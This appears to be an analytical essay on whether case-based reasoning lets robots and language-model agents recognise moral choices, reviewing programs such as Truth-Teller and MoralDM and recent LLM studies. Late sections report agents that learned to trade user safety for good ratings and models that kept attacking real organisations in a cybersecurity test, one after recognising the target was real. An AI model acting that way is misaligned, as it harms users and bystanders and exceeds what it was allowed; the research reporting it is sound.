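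A recogniser would need examples of both ordinary and unethical sales, and this system would collect both because its memory fills up through everyday work, whereas people filled the other case bases with dilemmas. But the stored score measures the buyer's satisfaction, so a routine sale of a disappointing kettle and a dishonest sale of a decent one could get the same score. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee call their system preliminary and imperfect, and the only evidence for it in the paper is this example.

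### A robot at the lift

The seller in the shop learns about a situation through conversation, but a robot moving around a building has to work it out from what it senses. In *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014), the robotics researcher AJung Moon describes a pilot study in which she and her colleagues programmed a PR2, a large robot made by Willow Garage, to share a lift with people while it delivered mail.

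The researchers asked eight people to consider 12 versions of the encounter. The person at the lift was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair, and was either already inside or still waiting. The robot's mail was either urgent or not. For each version, respondents ranked four responses by how appropriate they were: let the person go first, do nothing, ask the person to get out, or explain that the delivery was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. A learning program then tried out responses to each version, with the largest rewards for those ranked most appropriate and the largest penalties for those ranked least appropriate. When the robot meets someone at the lift, it finds the closest version and gives the response that people preferred.

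For urgent mail, respondents preferred the robot to start a conversation and thought doing nothing was the worst option. For other mail, they preferred it to give way and thought refusing was the worst. Their preferences didn't depend on who the person was or whether they were already inside. Moon takes the study as a sign that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context and is not just a set of inflexible rules. Yet a short rule, "If the mail is urgent, talk; otherwise, give way", reproduces the preferred response in all 12 scenarios. A larger survey might have found that people's answers change when the person uses a wheelchair, but these eight respondents' answers give no reason to prefer cases to rules.

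The PR2 does at least find the matching scenario itself from a physical scene, which the other programs did not have to do. But it was the researchers who noticed that sharing a lift raises questions about how to treat people, and they chose the facts that the robot would look for. If the doors open on a woman who has collapsed on the floor, the closest scenario may be a person inside the lift with nothing in hand. A robot with an urgent parcel would then ask her whether she is in a hurry. Narayanan (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, points out that a robot can't decide about or react to something it doesn't sense. But this robot might sense the woman and still have no scenario in which her lying on the floor matters.

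### What replaced these programs

Researchers now work with far more examples. The engineers' review board published 400 analysed scenarios, whereas Zhong and colleagues describe the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected over 40 million decisions about accidents involving self-driving cars, and SCRUPLES, a set of 32,000 real-life ethical situations. Most newer systems use such collections to train a model instead of retrieving individual cases. Others, such as Michael and Susan Anderson's medical programs, learn general principles from cases that an ethicist has judged. A 2024 design for an elder-care robot still uses case-based reasoning to decide when to bend a rule.

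The best-known trained model is Delphi, from 2021, which answers questions about the ethics of everyday situations. Zhong and colleagues report that its answers agreed well with human judgements, but that critics found them inconsistent and could change them by rewording the question. Delphi covers much more of ordinary life than Truth-Teller did, though its users still have to ask it a moral question, just as Truth-Teller's users had to enter a dilemma. Collections of ethical situations have the same limitation as a case base without ordinary cases. A model can learn from them which actions people approve of, but not how to tell a moral choice from an ordinary request, such as one to close the blinds.

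The survey's own framework also leaves out how a machine would notice that it has an ethical decision to make. Zhong and colleagues organise the field by where a system gets its ethical guidance, how it reaches a decision and how researchers evaluate it, and none of the five main questions they identify is about recognition. They find no standard way to evaluate these systems, and nearly half of the papers they examined on systems built from ethical theories or rules contained no evaluation.

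The programs' results are therefore hard to compare with one another. One set of researchers asked ethicists for marks out of ten, another tried to match the choices of people in experiments, and another offered a single worked example. On recognition, however, the answers are much the same:

| Program | What a case contained | How researchers tested it | Did it notice the moral choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
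| Truth-Teller | People, relationships, possible actions and reasons | Five ethicists graded 25 comparisons | No. A person entered both dilemmas. |
| SIROCCO | Events in order, with an ethical question | Compared its retrieval with other methods | No. A person supplied the case and the question. |
| MoralDM | A dilemma in logical form and the decision | Compared its choices with two psychological studies | No. It checked for sacred values, but only in dilemmas that people supplied. |
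| MoralDM with MAC/FAC | Single dilemmas or generalisations from several | Compared three conditions | No. It also started from moral scenarios. |
| Moral Case Classifier | A person, an action, a motive and a consequence | 59 training cases and 267 test cases | No. Every case was about killing or allowing to die. |
| Selling agent | A situation, an action and a score | One worked example | Not before acting. It scored each sale after the buyer's feedback. |
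| PR2 at the lift | One of 12 scenarios and the preferred response | Pilot survey of eight people, then programmed a robot | No. It identified the scenario, but people had chosen the scenarios. |

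## Who decides which features describe a case?

The home-care robot matched the missed dose to the hidden fall because its designers had included a column for requests for secrecy. A team thinking about medical safety could easily have recorded health risk, refusals of care and effects on a third person without thinking of secrecy.

Without that column the remaining weights add up to 0.7, so the robot has to divide each total by 0.7. The missed dose's similarity to the hidden fall becomes

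(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.7 = 0.58/0.70 = 0.83

and its similarity to the routine reminder becomes

(0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.7 = 0.60/0.70 = 0.86

| Stored case | Label | Similarity with the secrecy column | Similarity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refused medicine | moral | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| B: hiding a fall from a nurse | moral | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| C: closing the blinds | ordinary | 0.40 | 0.57 |
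| D: routine dose reminder | ordinary | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The nearest case is now an ordinary one, so the robot copies the label "ordinary" and misses the moral choice.

Case-based recognition faces a circularity objection. An agent can compare situations only after it has described them, and comparison can't recover facts that the description omits. The description must therefore include the facts that make a situation a moral choice, but whoever designed it to include them has already done much of the recognising.

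A cautious threshold doesn't solve the problem, because "Tell my daughter I missed my pill" now has exactly the same values as "Don't tell my daughter", so the robot must flag both requests or neither. The nearest moral case is only 0.03 behind the nearest ordinary one, so a robot designed to treat misses as far worse than false alarms might flag both.

But a robot that records a request for secrecy has not yet recognised a moral choice, because the man also asks for secrecy about the birthday present. The robot still needs the stored cases to tell the two requests apart. Rules face the same objection, since the engineer's rule about missed doses worked only because she had thought of the condition "asksToWithhold". So the objection gives designers no reason to prefer rules. It does weaken one of the main attractions of cases, because designers who don't have to define "moral" still have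 to guess which facts it depends on.

Conflicting labels in a case base can sometimes reveal a missing column. Without a column for secrecy, the birthday present and the gossip about the daughter's divorce have identical values, yet a carer labelled the present ordinary and the gossip moral. A program could search for such conflicts, each of which suggests that the carer was responding to something the description leaves out. But someone must label both cases before the program can find the conflict, and then work out which column to add.

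### A vocabulary that nobody chose for ethics

Designers might try to avoid choosing moral features by recording everything the robot can easily record: who is speaking, in which room, at what time, which list the instruction changes and who receives that list. In these terms, the man is telling the robot to leave an item out of a message that his daughter gets every night. Someone could enter those facts without suspecting a moral choice, so a useful description doesn't have to come from a person who has already spotted one.

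The difficulty is now in the similarity measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot records 40 equally weighted features, and only four of them bear on whether a request is a moral choice. When the man asks the robot to hide the missed dose, he is in the same kitchen, at the same time of day, as when he asked it not to order the soup again. The two requests agree on 30 of the 36 incidental features and one of the four important ones, which gives a similarity of 31/40, or 0.78. The patient who hid a fall was in a hospital, talking to a human carer. That case agrees with the new request on all four important features but only 12 incidental ones, so it scores 16/40, or 0.40. The robot has recorded the facts it needs, but the incidental features outweigh them, so it ranks the soup request as the closer match.

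If the designers raise the weights on the four important features, they have picked out the moral features after all. They could instead collect every case from the man's own home, so that the incidental features match about equally well, but one home may supply very few moral cases. A log of this kind also leaves out some important facts. For example, the robot may record that the daughter receives the summary but not that she uses it to decide whether to visit.

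### Learning the weights from labels

A program could instead search for weights that bring cases with the same label close together and push cases with different labels apart. If moral and ordinary requests are equally common at every hour, the time of day would get a weight near zero. Guarini's neural network went further and developed its own measure of similarity from the labels alone.

Even if a program learns from labelled cases, people must still recognise moral choices in order to label them. The program also can't learn a weight for a feature that isn't in its data. The examples must be varied too. If every moral case came from a hospital and every ordinary one from a home, the program might learn to classify any choice made in a hospital as moral.

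Models that learn from whole sentences don't need columns, but they also have trouble with variety. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, an early, small language model, to sort short descriptions by the kind of moral concern they involve, such as fairness or authority. The descriptions labelled as authority include one about kicking a child out of his birthday party and one about not telling one's mother about smoking weed, which have almost no wording in common.

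The researchers increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. The model's accuracy on new examples approached 100% on a comparison task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. On the moral task, its accuracy did not improve with one collection of situations and improved only slightly with the other. Liu and colleagues argue that a model will probably classify a new moral situation correctly only if it has trained on one with a similar meaning. A recogniser trained on hidden falls and hidden burns might therefore correctly classify a hidden missed dose, but fail when the man closes the blinds that his neighbour checks each morning.

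The labels may explain part of this result. People could reasonably file the secret smoking under honesty instead of authority, and more data won't help a model predict arbitrary choices. The researchers reply that the task is not too hard, because the model reached almost 100% on its training examples when it classified rules of thumb about the situations. But a model can also memorise inconsistent labels. The experiment used only moral situations, so it didn't test whether a model can learn to tell them from ordinary ones.

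### Comparing relations

MoralDM compared dilemmas by matching the relations within them and gave less weight to surface details. This would help with the incidental features, because a case in a hospital and a case in a kitchen can have the same pattern of relations. For example, a patient asks a carer to leave a fall out of a report for a nurse, just as the man asks the robot to leave a pill out of a summary for his daughter.

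The request about the soup has this pattern too:

- asks(man, robot, leaveOut(pill, summary)), goesTo(summary, daughter)
- asks(man, robot, leaveOut(soup, order)), goesTo(order, shop)

The two descriptions match perfectly. Adding a relation for reliance would not separate them, because the daughter relies on the summary and the shop relies on the order to know what to deliver. The important difference is that the daughter will falsely believe that her father took his pill, while the shop won't be misled. A relation for causing a false belief would separate the two requests, but to think of adding it, the designer has to work out why one of them is a moral choice.

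### Letting a language model write the description

Large language models offer a more promising answer, because nobody has to choose the features in advance. The robot could pass a transcript of the evening to a model, which would write a description for another program to compare with stored cases. That description could include the fact that the daughter relies on the summary, even though the designers never thought of it.

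But the model may leave something out. Suppose the designers keep the secrecy column and use a model to fill it in. If the model misses the request for secrecy in "Don't tell my daughter", the system may record a 0, which gives the case the same values as "Tell my daughter". Its similarity to the hidden fall then drops from 0.88 to 0.58, and its similarity to the routine reminder rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

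Tests of language models can hide this weakness, because most of them use scenarios without irrelevant details. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kilov and colleagues describe other ways writers "pre-highlight" moral features. Writers choose loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie" and build up to a forced choice. They can also count on readers to assume that every detail is there for a reason. The sentence "An old man asks his robot to hide a missed dose from his daughter" does much of this. The robot's log would be a long list of remarks about blinds, soup and television, with "Don't tell my daughter" somewhere in the middle.

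The researchers' two experiments, one on published scenarios and one on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts, used 12 scenarios each. For the new ones, they took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. Almost 600 people in each experiment compared answers in pairs and chose the one that better identified the morally important features. A statistical model turned these choices into a score β for each language model, with the answers of non-expert humans fixed at 0. The probability that a rater prefers a model's answer to the human one is

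1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published scenarios, which means raters would prefer its answer to a human's about 53% of the time. On the new scenarios it scored −0.35, or about 41%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 54% to 47%. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not differ significantly from humans on the published scenarios but scored 45% on the new ones. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from humans on the new scenarios. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini did worse than people on the new scenarios, but not by a wide margin.

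Several features of the design make the gap hard to interpret. The researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used the first answer from each model, which favoured the humans. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the scenarios. The new scenarios also differed from the published ones in several ways, so the buried facts may not explain the whole drop. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on any measure. Most people may be good at this task, or the raters, who were not chosen for their expertise, may have failed to recognise better answers.

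Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at finding the relevant features but better at identifying what further information would help, which is encouraging for a robot that can ask questions.

### When irrelevant details change the answer

A robot's transcript will also contain things that have no bearing on the moral choice but might still affect the model. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a short, unrelated story before a moral question. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station, and in a pleasant one, you make breakfast and read the newspaper. The researchers removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

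The model then had to choose between two actions. In 687 of the scenarios one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the action that follows the moral rule in these easy scenarios:

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
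| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's probability fell by about 20 points after a neutral story and by another 9 if the story was unpleasant, so most of the drop came from simply adding text. Qwen did well after neutral stories and lost about 12 points only after unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, lost about one point.

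Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. Letting models reason before they answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning linked the story to the choice on the grounds that the earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood.

Shaw and colleagues measured which action the models chose, not which features they recognised. A model might have failed to recognise the injured victim after reading about the drunk man, or it might have recognised the victim and given the injury less weight.

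The stories also affected how models judged other people. When Qwen rated everyday actions, unpleasant stories raised its average probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. A recogniser with this weakness might raise more false alarms after an unrelated mishap, such as soup boiling over.

### When the description stays the same

Kilov and colleagues (2026) tested the features directly. They treat moral sensitivity partly as stability, meaning that a model should keep listing the same morally relevant features when only irrelevant details change. This test doesn't require a list of correct answers. They also avoid using one language model to grade another, which would assume that the grader already has the ability being tested.

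They used GPT-5.4 to write over 4,000 scenarios and selected 1,000, covering five kinds of moral concern and settings ranging from personal relationships to institutions. The details they added as noise included the stories from Shaw and colleagues' experiment. Two experts checked 30 of the scenarios with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

To compare two lists, a program converts each feature into an embedding, finds its closest match in the other list and averages the results. If the clean scenario produces *n* features, the score is

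S = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, e′ⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of feature *i* from the clean scenario, e′ⱼ is the embedding of feature *j* from the noisy one, and cos measures how similar they are in meaning. The researchers also ran the comparison in the other direction. Every model scored at least 0.16 above the level for unrelated scenarios. To check that the measure could detect failure, they tried a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and several of its scores fell to about the level for unrelated scenarios or below it.

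An average can still hide the loss of the feature that matters most. Suppose a model lists five features of the clean missed-dose story and drops the request for secrecy from the noisy version. If the other four match at 0.90 and the closest match for secrecy is 0.62, the average is (4 × 0.90 + 0.62)/5 = 0.84, well within the range that the eight models achieved. Yet losing secrecy was enough to change the home-care robot's answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. Designers of a recogniser would need to know how often a model drops each feature, especially those that can change a label.

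The choice of scenarios may partly explain why this result is more optimistic than the 2025 result. The researchers used a dictionary that scores words for moral content, rejected scenarios that scored too low and favoured the clearest examples. In 2025 they had removed loaded language. A model may therefore be good at finding moral facts among distractions when the wording is overtly moral, but still miss facts in neutral wording, like the man's request.

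Even perfect stability would not show that a model can recognise moral choices. A recogniser has to be stable, because if a story about breakfast changes its answer, it is responding to something irrelevant. But it can also be stable by making the same mistake every time. Suppose a model lists health and independence as the issues raised by the missed dose, but omits the daughter's reliance on the summary. If it gives the same incomplete list whether or not the soup boils over, it will get a perfect score for stability. A recogniser that flagged every instruction, or none, would also be perfectly stable.

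*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A model that had learned what lists of moral features usually look like could produce a plausible list for almost any story. The 2026 test relies on earlier comparisons with people as evidence that models describe clean scenarios well, and does not check whether the list for each clean scenario is complete.

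### Telling context from distraction

A recogniser also has to change its answer when an important detail changes. If the man's secret is a birthday present instead of a missed pill, the robot should stop flagging the request. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the mixture of moral, non-moral and irrelevant considerations as one of the main difficulties in evaluating moral competence.

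Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes to moral scenarios they expected to matter. In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family. The researchers tested 22 models on 302 scenarios, along with every variation that made sense for each.

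Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios also became more willing to break the rule. Close relationships shifted their answers most, by 12 points, and explicit consequences least, by 8, whereas most models responded most strongly to consequences.

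Agreement on the original scenarios also poorly predicted whether a model would respond to context as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original scenarios, while OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%. But when the researchers added consequences or emotion, the shifts in OpenHermes's answers were closer to the shifts in people's answers. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 scenarios.

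A 10-point shift could reflect proper sensitivity to context or just a reaction to extra text, like Llama's in the experiment with stories. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control condition with irrelevant changes. The effect of the family variation is the hardest to attribute to extra text, because that variation usually replaces a few words and adds hardly any.

People can also dispute which changes ought to matter. The hostages were presumably terrified in the original scenario, so the screams may only present an old moral fact more vividly. Some philosophers think that a stranger's life counts as much as a relative's. They would regard the shift towards family as a bias and prefer a model that ignored the change. Researchers can measure whether an answer changes without settling such disputes, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant before they can call the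 change a success or a failure, so the circularity objection applies to the tests as well as to the robot.

### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 | Whether raters preferred the models' answers to people's |
| Shaw and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B | Change in moral choices and judgements after an irrelevant story |
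| Sauter and Schirmer, 2026 | 22 models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change in moral choices after a change in context |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super, Gemma 4 31B | Similarity of feature lists before and after irrelevant additions |

The newest models tested, which also had their reasoning set to high, gave the most encouraging result. That fits the idea that models are getting better at this, but the studies used different tests, so comparing them can't establish it. None of the four studies put the 2026 models through the 2025 comparison with people, and none covers the models developers have released since.

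All four studies also used only scenarios with something moral at stake, so they don't measure the rate of false alarms. If the robot asked a model for the morally relevant features of "Close the blinds", the model might well list privacy and respect for the man's wishes. Both are reasonable answers, but a robot that treated any such list as a sign of a moral choice would deliberate every time he wanted the blinds closed.

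## Which moral choices would a case-based agent miss?

Even if the home-care robot records every important fact it observes and ignores distractions, it can still miss moral choices because of what its case base contains, when it searches and how it learns. The measured evidence comes from other systems, such as a program that values houses and language-model agents that remember past tasks, so each failure is still a prediction for moral recognition. Experiments support some of these predictions much better than others.

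### Nothing like it in memory

The man asks the robot to speak in his late wife's voice, which it could copy from old videos. The robot records whose voice it is, that she has died and that he has been low since the funeral. Its closest earlier case is labelled "ordinary": he asked for a deeper voice because he found the usual one hard to hear. The two requests share most of their facts, so the robot labels the new one "ordinary" too.

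*Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) points out that retrieval assumes a usable case exists in memory. A nearest-case search returns a case even when none is usable. The minimum similarity suggested earlier would fail here, because only a few facts are new and the overall similarity is high. A better check would look for any fact that no stored case contains, such as imitating someone who has died. But new facts turn up constantly in a home (a lodger, a different brand of soup), so the robot would ask many needless questions.

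A threshold can also be too loose to reject anything. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that uses two similarity thresholds to check whether it has reused a retrieved case. All 108 retrievals in the analysis passed both. But the paper also reports that only 11 to 15 of the 27 to 31 retrieval attempts in each run passed, which suggests that the 108 had already been selected. The agent was working on familiar kinds of problem, so the result doesn't show that the thresholds fail to detect new ones. It also gives designers no evidence that the thresholds would reject a bad case, because they rejected none of the 108.

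Deleting cases can also create gaps in the robot's case base. Large case bases slow down searches, so designers delete cases, often the ones that save the least work. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, explain that this is dangerous because some cases are "pivotal", meaning that no other stored case can solve the same problem. Pivotal cases tend to be isolated, and a policy that favours frequently used cases may delete them.

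Smyth and Keane tested this on a program that values houses. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store up to 75. When it deleted the least useful cases first, the share of problems it could solve fell to 80%. Random deletion did slightly better, at 86%. Two policies that deleted redundant cases first kept it at 100%. Both policies require working out which cases can replace which others, and rely on the stored cases being a fair sample of future problems, which is doubtful when moral choices are rare.

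The loss of a case would be harder to spot in a recogniser than in the house program, which had no answer once it lost a pivotal case. If the robot deletes the case of the hidden fall, the missed dose still matches the birthday secret with a score of 0.80, so the robot answers "ordinary".

### Harm in small steps

In November the man is tired and asks the robot to tell a neighbour that he is resting. The robot correctly treats this as an ordinary request. He asks again on most days that winter, and by February he has spoken to nobody except the robot for three weeks. Each request matches the first one, so the robot flags none of them, even though the series as a whole harms him.

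The best remedy is to store longer periods as cases. The robot could compare a month of visits, outings and phone calls with months in which other patients became isolated. Someone must choose the length of the period and the totals to keep, because the robot can't search for every possible pattern. At 50 decisions a day, one month contains more than 1.1 million pairs of decisions alone. The robot would also have to keep a detailed history of the man's private life, and he might reasonably refuse this. The failure to notice growing isolation is only predicted, but it follows directly from comparing one decision at a time.

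### When nothing starts a search

At eleven one morning, the man is still in his bedroom with the door shut. He has given no instruction, and the robot has no task until lunch. Its case base includes a case about a carer who had to decide whether to enter a patient's room against his wishes. The robot never retrieves that case, because it searches only when it has an instruction or a planned action.

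A timer could start a search every hour, which would add 3,200 searches over 200 days with 16 waking hours each. If almost none of these involved a moral choice and the robot wrongly flagged 5%, it would raise about 160 extra false alarms. The robot could instead learn what usually happens and search when an expected event doesn't happen. For example, it would expect breakfast by nine, as if following one of Schank and Abelson's scripts.

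Expectations produce fewer needless searches, but they don't help the robot notice an omission that has become routine. If it has always left missed doses out of the summary, it expects to leave out the next one too. A person would have to tell it which duties to check. Like gradual harm, this failure is a prediction based on how retrieval works, and no experiment described here measures it.

### Facts out of reach

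A case-based agent can miss a moral choice when it doesn't know the fact that makes it one. Suppose a man asks a robot to let his nephew in, as he does most weeks, but this week the nephew has threatened him over money, out in the garden where the robot couldn't hear. If the robot knew about the threat, the request would closely match a stored case about a patient under pressure. Without that fact, the request looks the same as all the earlier ones, and no similarity measure can tell them apart.

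If only one visit in 200 involved pressure of this kind, the robot would never have enough reason to deliberate fully, however good its case base was. Under the earlier thresholds, it should still ask a brief question, such as whether the man would like it to stay in the room. He may find the question tiresome, since the nephew is usually welcome. He may also be too frightened to answer truthfully, and Briggs has shown how an operator can deceive a robot.

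An agent must also act on its doubts. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately scores whether a model detects that a question lacks a necessary fact and whether it then abstains, for instance by asking for clarification. A robot could detect that it lacked information about the visit and still open the door.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models which breached real organisations in misconfigured tests mostly believed the systems they reached were part of the exercise. One recognised that its target was real and continued, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped.

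### How one miss leads to the next

Since the carer corrected the robot about the birthday present, it has flagged requests to hide something from the daughter only if their health risk is above 0.4. That threshold is halfway between the risk of hiding the present (0) and the risk of hiding the fall (0.8).

Suppose the man now asks it to hide the missed blood-pressure tablet, with a health risk of 0.3. The robot treats the request as ordinary, nobody complains, and it stores the request with that label. The halfway point moves to 0.55. When he later forgets his blood thinner, his request still scores 0.88 against the hidden fall, but it scores 0.92 against the tablet. The robot misses a moral choice that it would have caught a week earlier, and stores that one as ordinary too:

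| Latest request stored as ordinary | Health risk | Robot now flags requests above |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday present | 0 | 0.40 |
| Missed blood-pressure tablet | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Missed blood thinner | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Two missed blood thinners | 0.6 | 0.70 |

Nobody changed a weight or a rule. Recalibrating the scores using the robot's own labels wouldn't help, because the robot would have labelled nearly all requests like these as ordinary.

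The robot could store only the decisions that a carer has checked. But if carers check only its alerts, they correct false alarms and never see the moral choices it misses. Each corrected false alarm can add an ordinary case close to the moral ones, as the birthday present did, and make the robot less likely to flag similar requests. Storing a missed choice with the correct label would make the robot more likely to flag them, but it never gets that correction. Misses can therefore become more likely even if the robot doesn't store them.

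Some systems also leave little for a reviewer to find. Watson and Marir describe one design in which a program may discard a new case that differs only slightly from a stored one, or merge the two.

Researchers have observed similar feedback in language-model agents. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that retrieve past tasks as examples. One writes code to answer questions about medical records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The table shows how often each succeeded with different ways of filling its memory:

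| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. The more closely a new task resembled a remembered one, the more closely the agents copied the old output, including its mistakes. Careful checking reversed the decline. The researchers call this human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with a known answer. That took them little effort, but nobody has known answers for the man's requests. An easier check, done by a language model, left the driving agent doing worse than if it had learned nothing.

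Deleting bad records depends on the same judgement. When Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results, the medical agent's success rate rose from 38.9% to 42.7% with the accurate check, but the network agent's fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge.

These experiments involve wrong answers, but *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to moral recognition. It uses 40 test situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated whatever had received good feedback, at the expense of the user or someone else. In one example, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, the models did nothing unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories themselves,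 so the rate doesn't show how often such memories would build up in practice.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its performance suddenly collapsed. In the preceding rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. A designer watching for a slow decline could miss a change like this. Telling the models to use memories only for reference reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. This instruction is easy to add, but most of the unsafe behaviour remained.

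Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can act on a faulty rule, record those actions, and then infer the same rule from the records. The robot might infer that the man wants his health kept private and leave missed doses out of thirty summaries. If a carer then deleted the rule, the robot could infer it again from those summaries.

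Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later faulty lessons, which fit this account but don't prove it. Their remedy is to keep the records, work out fresh guidance for each task and discard that guidance afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons. Mistakes in the records can still affect the new guidance, so the robot would also need someone to correct the summaries.

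### Views that change

A label that was right when a case was stored can later become wrong. Doctors in many countries used to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient and tell the relatives instead. A case base built from old hospital records might contain thirty such conversations, all labelled ordinary because the staff saw nothing to deliberate about. If a patient's daughter now asked to see his test results before he did, a robot using those records would find thirty close matches, treat her request as ordinary and send her the results.

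Giving old cases less weight doesn't solve this. Until somebody adds a case with the new label, all thirty are still labelled "ordinary", whatever their weight. It would also weaken the moral cases that the robot most needs, since rare cases are often old. If a case lost 10% of its weight each year, a twenty-year-old case of a hidden fall would keep only about 12% of its original weight.

A better remedy is to keep the record, note when it was labelled and have people review it. Reviewing ten thousand cases at a minute each would take about 167 hours, and the review would have to be repeated every few years. The reviewers would also need the authority to decide whether a new view is an improvement or just a fashion.

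This failure remains a prediction. Xiong and colleagues tested their agents on a changing sequence of tasks, and the agents that managed their memories carefully coped fairly well. But the researchers changed the kinds of task that arrived while the right answers to old tasks stayed the same.

### Twenty moral choices in 10,000

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are moral choices. It catches 90% of them, which is 18, and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499. Of its 517 alerts, only 18, about 3.5%, identify real moral choices.

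Catching all 20 would raise that share to only 3.9%. For half the alerts to be right, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.18%. Overall accuracy would mislead them, because a robot that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 95% for this one.

At 50 decisions a day, an agent takes 200 days to make the 10,000 decisions. A carer who answers the alerts from one home gets two or three a day, with a real one about every eleven days. A support centre for 100 homes gets roughly 260 a day, of which nine are real. Someone there who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 96% of the time, and staff who learn this will probably read the alerts less carefully. Hospital staff who work with constantly beeping monitors call this problem alarm fatigue.

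Careless answers could cancel the benefit of the recogniser. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the robot's errors total 499 + 2 × 50 = 599, compared with 1,000 if it never flags anything. But if staff wrongly dismiss nine of the 18 real alerts, the total rises to 499 + 11 × 50 = 1,049, and the household would be better off without the recogniser. Each wrong dismissal also labels a moral choice as ordinary, this time with a person's approval. The rates and harm values are invented, and how people would respond to moral alerts is a prediction.

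Showing people similar cases might help them answer. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a display that plots an alert among its most similar past cases. Distance on the plot represents similarity, and colour shows whether each past case was fraud. A similar display could show a carer that the missed dose is close to both the hidden fall and a routine reminder. But the fraud system uses cases whose true class is known. If the robot had stored the moral choices it missed earlier as ordinary cases, the display would plot a real alert among cases marked ordinary and could falsely reassure the carer.

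### What an audit has to find

Better answers to alerts would not help catch the two misses, because they are among the 9,483 decisions that the robot didn't flag. An auditor who read 500 of these at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one miss. She would have to read almost 2,800 to have an even chance.

She could do better by starting with decisions that scored just below the threshold or that conflict with the label of a similar case. This would find moral choices that the robot nearly caught, but probably not the request for the late wife's voice, which the robot confidently matched to an ordinary case. To find that one, she needs information from outside the robot's scores, such as a relative's account of the man's grief. Similarly, a pharmacist's count of leftover pills could reveal missed doses that the summaries left out.

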